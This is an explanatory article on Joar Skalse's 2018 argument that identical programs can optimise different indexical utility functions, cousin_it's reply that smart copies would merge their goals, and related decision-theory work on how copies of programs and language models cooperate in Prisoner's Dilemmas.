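# Same source code, different utility functions: Joar Skalse's 2018 argument and cousin_it's reply

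## The 2018 exchange and the ideas it uses

In decision theory and artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, so a computer program can be an agent. Joar Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions*, argued that two agents running the same program need not have the same goal. He posted this on 10 July 2018 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, and on the AI Alignment Forum, its sister site for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

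Skalse's example was a program with a goal like "gain resources". Each of two copies tries to gain resources for itself, so they work toward different outcomes. Such a goal is indexical, meaning that a full statement of it contains a word such as "I" or "my" and its content depends on which agent holds it. In the comments, a reader called cousin_it agreed that copies can end up with different goals, but thought this could happen only to agents that "aren't very smart". A very smart agent, he wrote, would change its goal at startup, before it observed anything, to a weighted sum of what all the copies selfishly want.

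### Origin and reception

The post is three short paragraphs long and came out of a writing day at a summer programme run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. On 10 July, everyone attending had the whole day to write up ideas for the Alignment Forum. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects the 28 resulting posts. The time stamp on Skalse's post on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, is 21:51 UTC, about ninety minutes after the Alignment Forum's beta version was announced.

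Skalse later earned a doctorate in computer science at Oxford, and King's College London's profile *Joar Skalse* lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in technical AI safety. cousin_it is Vladimir Slepnev, who ran the AI Alignment Prize with Zvi Mowshowitz. Slepnev accepted that copies of a program can cooperate. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) credit him with the first proof that a program which cooperates only when it can prove its opponent will cooperate does cooperate with itself.

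Skalse's post received 11 points in the forum's vote tally. The most popular of the day's 28 posts got 87, and only three got fewer than 11. The post ranked higher by number of comments, with 11; only five other posts had more. One commenter, Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, suspected a lack of "AISFP context" and asked, "Why should I care about this result?" AISFP was the AI Summer Fellows Program, the MIRI event, which ran from 27 June to 14 July according to CHAI (2018), a Berkeley research centre that had a researcher there. Nobody in the thread replied to Shah, though the newsletter linked to the post six days later.

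A good answer would have been that the result bears on cooperation. People tend to expect two copies of a program to cooperate because they assume that copies are on the same side. If copies can have incompatible goals, that expectation is mistaken unless something else supports it. The question is also more practical now than it was in 2018. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a paper on strategic games between AI agents, notes that interacting agents already commonly run on the same family of models, if not the same system.

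### Copies and utility functions

Skalse used "source code" in its ordinary sense, the text of a program. Copies are two or more running instances of the same source code. S stands for the program, X for everything an instance remembers and senses, and Y for its output, as in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Copies share S, but their X may differ, and then Y may differ too, just as one chess program plays different moves in different positions. Chris van Merwijk, another commenter, thought that some difference in context was unavoidable, because without it there would be only one instance.

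Skalse defines a utility function as a function u: W → ℝ from possible states of the world to real numbers. An agent optimises u when it pushes its environment towards states with higher values of u. Suppose a coin lies between agents A and B. "A has the coin" and "B has the coin" are different states of the world. If u gives 1 to the first and 0 to the second, then any agent that optimises u, including B, tries to get the coin to A.

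The definition is behavioural. An agent's utility function depends on what the agent steers the world towards, and the function need not appear in its code. Skalse granted that the notion of optimising was "not entirely unambiguous" and declined to make it more precise. That is reasonable in a post of this length, but some of the disagreement among the commenters stems from this ambiguity.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

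The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual test case for cooperation. Historians generally credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it on colleagues in 1950. In the story used to explain it, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each robber gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep silent. Keeping silent counts as cooperating, and confessing counts as defecting.

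Prisons and robbers are inessential. In the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) starts from, all that matters is the order of four payoffs. A lone defector gets the most, each of two cooperators gets the next most, each of two defectors gets less than that, and a lone cooperator gets the least. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit, with A's payoff first in each cell:

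| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore gains 1 by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. If both agents follow this reasoning, each gets 1, whereas each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated.

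The payoffs are values of each agent's own utility function, not sums of money, so an agent that cared about the other's winnings would have different payoffs. Mutual cooperation also produces the largest total, 4 compared with 3 when only one agent defects, so the agents cannot both do better than plain cooperation by randomising independently between their moves.

### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), a collection of his *Scientific American* columns, that rational players should cooperate rather than defect. He compared the choice to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in different counties who each divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. Similarly, if reasoning alone determines the right move in a Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone who reasons correctly will make the same move, and the only question is which shared move is better. On the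 payoffs in the table, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so each should cooperate.

This is superrationality: players who know they reason alike should choose as if choosing for all of them. Hofstadter's condition is demanding. The players must be rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on that, and so on without end. The argument is older than the name, and Barasz and colleagues trace it to Rapoport in the 1960s. They call it controversial, "to say the least", to think that knowing the other player has a similar mind is enough for the argument to work.

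Hofstadter tested superrationality on twenty friends. Each sent him a single C or D, which counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would have earned $57 if all had cooperated, and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. One of the six had tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector. The result is some evidence against expecting superrationality from clever people, but it is weak evidence about copies, because copies run the same program and Hofstadter could only hope that his friends thought alike.

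### Causal and updateless decision theory

Sidney Nagel, one of the fourteen, lost sleep over his answer. He wanted to cooperate and could not justify it, because "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". That is how an agent reasons under causal decision theory (CDT). By the definition in Joyce (2009), *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, an agent should take the action that causally promotes good outcomes, even if taking it is a sign of bad outcomes that it does not cause. The agent picks the act *a* with the highest value of

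U(a) = Σ P(K) · u(a, K),

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two hypotheses are enough: the other player cooperates, with probability p, or defects, with probability 1 − p. The sums are then

- cooperate: 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p
- defect: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defection scores 1 more than cooperation whatever p is. The agent uses the same p in both lines because its own move cannot cause the other player's move. Two choices are linked when the same reasoning produces both, so that they must, or probably will, be the same. CDT gives such links no weight.

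Updateless decision theory (UDT) does give them weight. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Wei Dai's post on the idea to 13 August 2009, before the idea had that name. Dai asked readers to imagine being a program S that has received input X and must choose an output Y. Every run of S on X will output Y, and so will every run on X of a differently written program that is logically equivalent to S. On this view, two copies that receive the same input are making a single decision, so the agent should choose the output with the best overall consequences across all the places where these programs run.

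When most agents learn something, they discard the possibilities it rules out and plan for the rest. An agent that follows UDT is called "updateless" because it keeps to the plan that looked best at the start. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the optimal agent as the one with the best policy, or mapping from observations to actions, as estimated by its prior, the probabilities it held before it observed anything.

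A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows the difference. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this refuses, because paying would lose $100 and gain nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing had an expected value of $0. An agent that follows UDT therefore pays, while one that follows CDT refuses, although it would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss.

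Dai's UDT proposal was incomplete. He assumed that the agent had some way of estimating the logical consequences of its own output, and called the handling of such uncertainty an open problem. When cousin_it considered Skalse's copies, he used UDT's approach of judging from before any observation, but applied it to what the agent wants as well as to what it does.

### Shared goals and linked choices

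Copies might cooperate because they share goals. If A and B optimise the same utility function, neither can gain by exploiting the other. They cannot be in a Prisoner's Dilemma together, because A would have to rank "A alone defects" highest and B would have to rank it lowest. cousin_it noted in a post on UDT that in any game where all the players have the same utility function, everyone using UDT is an equilibrium that gives them all the highest expected utility available.

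Copies might also cooperate because their choices are linked. When the same reasoning produces both moves, it is impossible, or at least unlikely, that one copy cooperates and the other defects, so the copies get 2 each or 1 each. They can cooperate this way even if they want different things, but they must reason alike about the decision and treat the link as a reason to cooperate, which agents that follow CDT do not do.

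These are easy to confuse because identical code seems to guarantee both. In his post, Skalse disputes only that it guarantees shared goals.

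## The case that identical code can have conflicting goals

Skalse applies his behavioural definition of optimising to two copies of the "gain resources" program in one environment. Each copy pushes towards states in which it has more resources itself, and those states are different for the two copies. By his definition, the copies are therefore optimising different utility functions, even though their code is identical.

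The argument works only if "gain resources" means gaining them for oneself. Skalse left this to the reader, saying only that he meant the goal "in some intuitive sense". A program that tried to increase the total amount of resources, whoever held them, would not serve as an example. The shared environment also matters, because it lets the copies act on the same world states. If each had its own world, nobody could observe them working toward conflicting outcomes.

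In symbols, the copies have in common a function f(w, i), which gives the value of world state w for agent i. This is not yet a utility function in Skalse's sense, because a utility function takes a world state and nothing else. Filling in the agent turns it into one:

- U₁(w) = f(w, 1)
- U₂(w) = f(w, 2)

Two copies with identical code have the same f, but U₁ and U₂ are guaranteed to be the same only if f ignores its second argument, giving each state the same value whichever copy is filled in.

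Suppose the copies share ten units of some resource. The table gives their utilities for two ways of splitting the units and for a third state in which one unit is gone.

| Copy 1 holds | Copy 2 holds | U₁ and U₂ if each counts its own units | U₁ and U₂ if each counts the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 8 and 2 | 10 and 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 and 8 | 10 and 10 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 and 3 | 9 and 9 |

Copies that count their own units rank the two ten-unit splits in opposite orders, while copies that count the total are indifferent between them. The last row shows the result if copy 1 starts with 2 units, seizes 5 from copy 2, and loses one of them in the struggle. If copy 1 counts its own units, it gained from the fight, going from 2 to 6. If both copies count the total, both would consider the fight a waste because it reduced the total by one.

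Skalse's argument establishes only that the copies' utility functions differ. How much the copies conflict depends on the environment. When they divide exactly ten units with none left over, U₁ and U₂ always add up to 10, so whatever one copy gains the other loses. But if they could work together and end up with 9 units each, both would prefer that to either of the ten-unit splits. Two copies of a program that counts its own winnings could easily face a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the conflict is only partial.

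### What "me" refers to

Several commenters on Skalse's post traced the result to self-reference. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, imagined that both agents' source code contains the instruction to maximise "the resources that I have control over", which corresponds to f with i left unspecified. In Agent 1 this becomes a utility function about Agent 1's resources, and in Agent 2 it becomes one about Agent 2's. He concluded that what people are tempted to call a utility function in the code is not a valid mapping from world states to numbers until someone specifies the agent, because "me" and "I" are undefined.

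Skalse uses "utility function" in a way that keeps its connection to conflict, and that connection is the reason to care whether copies share one. Someone could resist Skalse's conclusion by calling f the real utility function, in which case the copies do have the same one. Nothing forbids that usage, but two copies could then have the same utility function and still fight over every unit.

The commenter Vaniver described two clones, Alice and Bob. Alice optimises for dollars in her wallet and Bob for dollars in his. They fight over dollars because cloning did not produce "arrows pointing at the same wallet". Vaniver was willing to say that the clones have the same source code. But he questioned how far the argument extends, because he could not see how to produce such a conflict without a pointer that refers to different things for different copies.

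The argument does not apply to goals that don't refer to the agent holding them. Copies of a program whose goal is to eradicate malaria would all want the same outcome. They might still disagree about means if they had seen different evidence. Each might also try to get money for its work, but it would not mind another copy having the money instead, provided that copy would use it equally well.

Pointers can be easy to miss, however. Linda Linsefors offered what she called an even simpler example, reward learners, which are programs that learn from a numerical signal that measures how well they are doing. Two copies will each optimise their own reward signal, she wrote, and these are "two different things in the physical world". Suppose that two identical robots each have a reward button on their casing. If they learn to pursue the signal itself, robot 1 will work to get button 1 pressed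 and robot 2 to get button 2 pressed. No programmer had to write "my button" anywhere, since each robot's learning program is wired to its own button.

### Whether a difference of location is enough

Chris van Merwijk thought the point applied far more widely. In his view, copies in different places already have different utility functions, even without explicit self-reference. His example was a pair of identical worms, whose atoms are not in exactly the same location. He thought the same was true of programs in a computer simulation, because the simulation runs each instance in a different context. He concluded that almost all possible agents probably have this property, and that it would take "a very complex and specific ontological model", a particular way of representing what exists, for two copies to have the same utility function.

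A commenter called philh replied that, by the post's definitions, those agents would be optimising the same utility function, "just by taking different actions".

This is a correct objection to the claim that location is enough. Suppose that two copies of a program have the goal of painting a certain fence white and start at opposite ends. One works eastwards and the other westwards, but both push towards the state in which the fence is white. Their different routes don't matter under Skalse's definition, which depends only on the state an agent pushes towards.

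The worms are a harder case, and thermostats help with it because they are simpler. Suppose two thermostats of the same model, both set to 20°C, are in different rooms. Neither contains anything like the word "I", but one pushes towards states in which the first room is at 20°C and the other towards states in which the second room is. If an electrician connects both to the sensor and heater of a single room, they push towards the same state, wherever they hang. So the connections matter, and location matters only where it changes them. Van Merwijk was right that copies can differ in what they optimise without explicit self-reference, but wrong to attribute this to location itself.

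philh has a possible comeback. One could describe each thermostat as pushing for 20°C in every room, with the bad luck of being able to heat only one. While copies stay out of each other's way, their behaviour fits this description as well as the other, and Skalse's definition, which he left loose on purpose, does not choose between them. Competition does. Put one piece of food between two hungry worms. A worm that pushed towards states with more fed worms in them would have no reason to get there first, whereas a worm that pushed towards its own being fed would hurry. If worms behave in the second way, as one would expect, then they have different utility functions, and van Merwijk's verdict on his own example stands.

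His claim about almost all possible agents is much less well supported. He offered no way of counting possible agents, and goals like the one about the white fence are easy to think of. He may have been closer to right about what it takes to build an agent with such a goal. A program that reacts only to what is in front of its camera will tend to have goals about whatever that is. Copies can share the goal of painting one particular fence only if each copy represents it as the same fence, wherever that copy stands.

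### Armstrong's selfish copies

The idea predates 2018. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) deals with choices by agents who do not know which of several identical observers they are. Under one of its axioms, two copies with the same knowledge and the same preferences will not give up anything of value to change each other's decisions. Armstrong added that one cannot take the same preferences for granted with copies, "who are generally assumed to be selfish towards each other". He repeated the remark in *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, part of a series of LessWrong posts presenting the paper in November 2011.

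Further on in the paper, Armstrong considers copies that are entirely selfish towards each other and writes that they "do have different goals". Armstrong took this as a starting assumption, but Skalse reached the same conclusion seven years later by deriving it from a definition of optimising.

Copies can end up with different goals even when they aren't selfish. Suppose two copies of a bodyguard program each have the goal "protect my owner", and the owners are enemies. The copies would be in conflict even if each were willing to sacrifice itself for its owner, because the goal is indexical and "my owner" refers to a different person for each copy.

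Armstrong sorted agents by what they care about. Selfless agents have a goal that does not depend on anyone's welfare, including their own. The goal need not be kind, and his examples are hugging sick orphans and drowning cute kittens. Altruistic agents care about everybody's welfare, which they may add up or average. Selfish agents care only about their own. He also described a mixed type, the copy-altruistic agent, who would rather have a chocolate bar herself than let Snow White get it, but is equally happy for her own copy to eat it. Such an agent is selfish towards the rest of the world, yet her copies share a utility function, because f gives the same value for each of them.

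These differences change what identical agents do. In a puzzle that Armstrong took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one woman, Sleeping Beauty, and on tails it creates two identical ones in identical rooms. Each Beauty, without knowing how the coin fell, may pay £x for a coupon worth £1 if it fell tails. Being identical, they all decide alike. The expected value of buying depends on whose profits count:

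- For a selfless Beauty, who will spend any profit on her cause, tails brings in the profit twice: ½(−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2. She should pay up to £2/3.
- For a selfish Beauty, only her own profit counts: ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x. She should pay up to £0.50.
- For a Beauty who hates her copy, perhaps because the two will have to fight to the death a week later, the copy's profit on tails cancels her own: ½(−x) + ½ · 0 = −x/2. She should pay nothing.

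Armstrong needed an extra axiom to derive the price selfish Beauties would pay, because his rule about copies with the same preferences does not apply to them. Under this axiom, they pay up to £0.50, the same as altruistic Beauties who care about average welfare. Only the altruists share a utility function, but an onlooker cannot tell from the price which kind of Beauty is paying it. The onlooker would need to see a choice that sets one copy's interests against another's, such as the choice between holding 8 units and holding 2.

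Wei Dai asked what a selfish Beauty should do if someone tells her that she is in Room 1, where the only Beauty lives if the coin fell heads, and then offers her a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, answered that it depends on when she decides. If she plans before she learns her room, buying the ticket at price x gains her 1 − x on heads. On tails she has an even chance of being in Room 2, where she never pays, so her expected loss is x/2. Leaving out the coin's factor of ½, the total is 1 − 3x/2, so she plans to buy at any price below $2/3. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, the loss on tails is x and the total falls to 1 − 2x, so she will now buy only below $1/2.

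New information usually changes an agent's probabilities but not its goals. According to Armstrong, learning which room she is in also changes a selfish Beauty's utility function. Before the news, her utility on tails is the average of f(w, 1) and f(w, 2). Afterwards, it is just f(w, 1). Someone who trades with her both before and after could exploit the change. Wei Dai took this inconsistency as one reason to think that Armstrong's treatment of selfish preferences was wrong. An altruistic Beauty who averages over everyone in the world can't be exploited this way. She would pay up to $2/3 both times, because her utility function does not depend on which Beauty she turns out to be.

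## Whether copies with conflicting goals still cooperate

If copies of a program can have conflicting goals, two agents can be copies without being on the same side. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, their goals must conflict. Suppose A and B both valued the sum of their payoffs. In the table given earlier, mutual cooperation would be worth 4 to each of them, a lone defection 3, and mutual defection 2. Each would lose 1 by defecting, whatever the other did, so neither would be tempted to defect. The game is a dilemma only if each copy wants the points for itself, which is an indexical goal. Anyone who argues that copies should cooperate in it therefore needs a reason other than shared goals. The usual reason is that copies choose alike, which Skalse's argument does not refute.

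### The argument from linked choices

Suppose A thinks that B will make the same move as A with probability q, whichever move A makes. If A cooperates, it gets 2 when B matches it and 0 when B does not. If A defects, it gets 1 when B matches it and 3 when B does not. The expected payoffs are

- cooperate: 2q + 0(1 − q) = 2q
- defect: 1q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q

Cooperating is better for A when q is greater than 3/4. If both copies run a deterministic program on the same input, q is 1, and A gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The calculation doesn't include B's welfare, so A would cooperate even if it hated B.

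This is Hofstadter's superrationality, extended to allow an imperfect link. The link must be stronger when the stakes are higher. If a lone defector got 11 instead of 3, defecting would be worth 11 − 10q, and cooperation would need q above 11/12. Two near-copies might therefore cooperate only when the gain from defecting is small.

The calculation follows evidential decision theory (EDT), which rates an act by the agent's expected utility given that it does the act. CDT rejects the calculation because its two lines use different probabilities that B cooperates, q if A cooperates and 1 − q if A defects, even though A's move has no effect on B's. Two CDT agents can know that they are copies, correctly predict that both will defect, and still defect.

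They end up with 1 each, while copies that take the link into account get 2 each. When the copies are exact, no run of the program ever gets 3. This makes it look weaker for a defender of CDT to reply that the second pair were merely lucky in their opponents and that each could have had 3. The reply also looks weaker because a programmer who writes the code for both copies causes both moves, and so should make them cooperate even by CDT's standards. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, makes a similar point with an imaginary brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with one another. An agent that follows CDT would decline the brand, but a common ancestor of the agents would want all of them to have it.

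### When the link holds and when it breaks

Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. Examples are "we will choose alike" and "we will choose differently". He calls a linking self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. Copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma who believe that they will choose alike compare a payoff of 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so both cooperate and the belief comes true. Copies who believe that they will choose differently compare 0 for cooperating with 3 for defecting, so both defect and the belief turns out false.

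Copies with conflicting goals can still have a self-confirming link between their decisions. Two selfish copies have different utility functions, but A reasons about A's points in the same way that B reasons about B's points, so the same belief leads both to the same move. They need to share the function f(w, i), which gives the value of world w for agent i. A selfish agent and an altruistic one do not share this function. Armstrong imagines many philosophers betting on the size of the universe, some selfish and some altruistic. He concludes that the two groups are not linked, because they would bet differently even if they all believed they were.

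Exact copies can choose differently if they have different information. Suppose someone falsely tells A, but not B, that the other player is a stranger. A sees no link between their choices and defects, while B sees one, cooperates, and gets 0. A cautious copy would lower q to allow for this. Irrelevant differences, such as the colour of the walls, do no harm if the program ignores them.

Unequal positions are a more serious problem. Armstrong writes that non-symmetric agents can disagree about who should get most of the gains, which turns cooperation into "a negotiation rather than a simple decision". Suppose two copies can produce 10 units together. A has tools and could produce 4 alone, while B could produce nothing. Splitting all 10 equally gives them 5 each. Splitting only the 6 they gain by cooperating gives A 7 and B 3. Both copies do better under either split than they would alone,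 but A prefers the second and B prefers the first.

Believing that they will follow the same rule does not help the copies here. A would propose its own favourite rule, expecting B to match it, and B would do the same, so the two proposals would differ. The linking is not self-confirming by Armstrong's definition. He sets this problem aside in his own theory, and says the theory is incomplete until someone adds a fair, or at least agreed, way to divide gains. Linked choices also do not help when only one copy has a choice to make.

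### Programs that can inspect each other

A copy can rely on a link only if it knows the link exists. By August 2010, cousin_it had posted *AI cooperation in practice* on LessWrong, about programs that can read each other's source code. Program A checks every proof up to some enormous length. It cooperates if it finds a proof that A and B make the same move, and otherwise defects. B does the same, possibly with a different proof system. cousin_it argued that the two would cooperate, but warned that he had been studying the relevant logic for only four days. Until then, he wrote, this strategy had worked only by "reasoning from symmetry", which requires the programs to be copies.

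His program is safe against an opponent that always defects, because it could cooperate only after finding a proof of something false. It is also far too slow to be practical. cousin_it guessed that the programs would need a proof of length about 10,000, and a commenter estimated that a computer the size of the universe could search proofs only up to a length of about 500.

LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues compare several programs of this kind in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. CliqueBot cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects against a program that does the same thing in different code. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even though each one's decision depends on the other's, as cousin_it proved using Löb's theorem. The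 theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. FairBot's code guarantees that it cooperates with itself if there is a proof that it does, so by the theorem there is such a proof.

PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that cooperate with everyone.

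The people who submit these programs can be selfish and follow CDT. If two players have CliqueBots and one switches to a program that always defects, the other's CliqueBot reads the new code and defects too, so the player who switched scores one point less. Reading source code thus creates a causal connection, which superrationality does not require.

In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan recalled a tournament in which many entrants searched the opponent's code for a string of characters that signalled cooperation. A program could contain the string and still defect, and Filan doubted that the approach made sense on reflection. But he thought simple tricks could be better than nothing for a program without much computing power.

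*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which each player submits a program to maximise its own payoff. The programs receive only a number that measures, perhaps with some noise, how different they are, which is much less information than the full source code.

In one of their examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Each program has a threshold and cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If one player then lowers its threshold by a small amount d, its program defects with probability 2d, which gains the player 2d. But the gap also makes the other program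 defect with probability d, which loses the player 3d, so the player does better to leave its threshold at 1. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used earlier, the gain and the loss are equal, and mutual cooperation is only just an equilibrium.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number measuring how different two programs are can support every cooperative outcome that full access to source code can. If an outcome gives each player at least as much as the other player could hold it down to, then that outcome is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. The theorem allows a measure designed for the purpose, such as one that is 0 for a single favoured pair of programs and 1 for every other pair. It therefore does not show that natural measures of similarity work as well.

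A second theorem assumes a more natural measure, which is symmetric and lowest for copies. It applies to a class of symmetric games that includes their Prisoner's Dilemma. In these games, an equilibrium gives both players equal payoffs unless another equilibrium is better for both. The rough reason is that a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's program. This settles how the gains are divided without negotiation, but only in games where the players start in equal positions.

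Learning to cooperate in this way proved harder. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each network's payoff was −1 for full mutual cooperation and −5 for full mutual defection. The networks took turns adjusting to each other. When they started from random settings, they generally ended in mutual defection, and in each of the 26 runs at least one network's payoff was below −5. The researchers then added an earlier stage that trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. With this stage added, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of the first stage but lost some of that cooperation when they began adjusting to each other.

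### Language models trained against themselves

Instances of a language model are a familiar example of copies, since they run on the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. A 2026 research note, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, describes an experiment on Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6. RL is reinforcement learning, training that makes high-scoring responses more likely.

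The experimenters wrote 32 prompts, each a Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance with the same weights and prompt. In one, two market stalls must each decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it. The payoffs were each 1 lower than in the earlier table, which leaves the threshold at 3/4. Some prompts increased the lone defector's payoff from 2 to 10, which raises the threshold to 11/12.

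For each prompt, the experimenters sampled a group of 16 responses, scored each by the points it would earn on average against the others, and reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. Suppose 90% of a large group cooperates. A cooperating response scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and a defecting one scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. The average is 0.9, so training favours defection. As defection spreads, everyone's score falls, but a defecting response still scores higher than a cooperating one in the same group.

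In the note's sample responses to the market-stall prompt, Kimi held the price at steps 1 and 35 of training, reasoning that an identical instance would do the same. At step 70, when training ended, it still recognised that the other vendor was an identical instance, but slashed the price because that paid more whatever the other vendor did.

Kimi's stated views also shifted toward CDT. In 1,000 samples asking for the correct decision theory, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. On a benchmark with 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi answered yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none before training.

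The change in play was predictable. The note cites a 2021 theorem, which Skalse and Linsefors helped to prove, about settings where reward depends on an agent's overall policy as well as on the action it takes. In those settings, certain reinforcement learners that explore enough can settle only on behaviour characteristic of CDT. The note's main finding, that the change spread to abstract opinions, was less predictable. The note cautions that companies are very unlikely to train models on games this close to the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, and that other training might easily override the effect.

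Kimi's instances shared the same weights with each other both before and after training, so shared weights alone cannot make them cooperate. The scoring also mattered, since it rewarded each response for its own points, much as each of Linsefors's reward learners pursues its own signal. A commenter on the note pointed out that rewarding a team's total would reinforce mutual cooperation instead.

In the prompts with a payoff of 10, defection is a poor measure of whether a model ignores the link. If only one instance defects, the two score 9 points in total, against 2 if both cooperate. If both cooperate independently with probability p, each expects 9p − 8p² points. This is highest when p is 9/16, at about 2.5 points each, compared with 1 each if both always cooperate. Copies that chose the best policy for all of them would therefore defect about 44% of the time.

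The experiment also provides little evidence about exact copies, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Two instances have the same probability of cooperating but may make different moves. If an instance knows that probability exactly, its own move gives it no further evidence about the other's, and EDT recommends defecting. If it considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, cooperating raises its estimate of the other's chance of cooperating from 1/2 to 2/3, which is below the 3/4 that EDT requires. EDT recommends cooperating only if the instance thinks the probability is likely to be close to 0 or 1.

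A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that training would not produce the behaviour CDT recommends if the experimenters fixed the randomness so that both instances always made the same move. On Kimi's payoffs, every cooperating response would then score 1 and every defecting response 0, so training would favour cooperation.

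## cousin_it's reply: merge the goals before observing anything

The comments on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) include an example in which a link between two copies of an agent cannot help, because only one of them has a choice. A machine is about to copy an egoist. Afterwards, one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to give the 2 units away, because it could turn out to be either copy. But if the chooser is still an egoist when it decides, it takes the 1 unit.

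cousin_it's reply to Skalse would prevent this reversal. Before it observes anything, the agent replaces its selfish goal with the merged utility function

U = p₁·U₁ + p₂·U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the copies' selfish utility functions and p₁ and p₂ are the agent's prior probabilities of being each copy. For any world state w, this is the value that an agent expects for itself if it does not yet know which copy it is. Once the agent has adopted U as its goal, it keeps U even after it finds out.

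In Dai's example, let p be the prior of being the chooser. The merged utility function gives these values:

- keep 1 unit: 1·p + 0·(1 − p) = p
- give 2 units: 0·p + 2·(1 − p) = 2 − 2p

Giving is better when p is below 2/3. If the agent considers itself equally likely to become either copy, giving is worth 1 and keeping is worth 1/2, so the chooser gives. But if the agent is 80% sure of becoming the chooser, giving is worth 0.4 and keeping is worth 0.8, so the chooser keeps. Merging therefore makes the copies agree on what the chooser should do, even when that means keeping the unit.

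The same threshold appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If p is now the weight on A's payoff, A does better by cooperating when p is below 2/3, whatever B does. B does better by cooperating when its own weight, 1 − p, is below 2/3. Both therefore cooperate when p is between 1/3 and 2/3. If p is 0.8, they agree that A should defect and B should cooperate, which gives A 3 points and B none.

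It matters whether "startup" comes before or after the copying. If an agent rewrites its goal and a machine then copies it, the rewriting causes both copies to have the merged goal, and even a CDT agent can see the benefit. But Skalse described two copies placed in an environment, which suggests two separate startups. In that case, a CDT agent would reason that rewriting its own goal doesn't change the other copy's. In Dai's example, rewriting would lose it a unit if it turned out to be the chooser and gain it nothing if it turned out to be the other copy, so it would stay selfish, however smart it was. Copies that start separately merge their goals only if they treat their decisions to merge as linked. After merging, they share a goal and no longer need the link.

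### Skalse's rejoinder

Skalse agreed that agents with different preferences have an incentive to cooperate, provided that enforcing cooperation takes fewer resources than conflict. He thought that adopting a shared utility function through acausal trade might be a way to enforce it with very few resources. In acausal trade, agents that cannot communicate each do something for the other because each can work out that the other will reciprocate. He allowed that some agents might do this just because of their priors. But the incentive exists for any agents with different preferences, whether or not they are copies. He wrote that, by the same argument, one would rarely expect to find two very intelligent agents with different utility functions.

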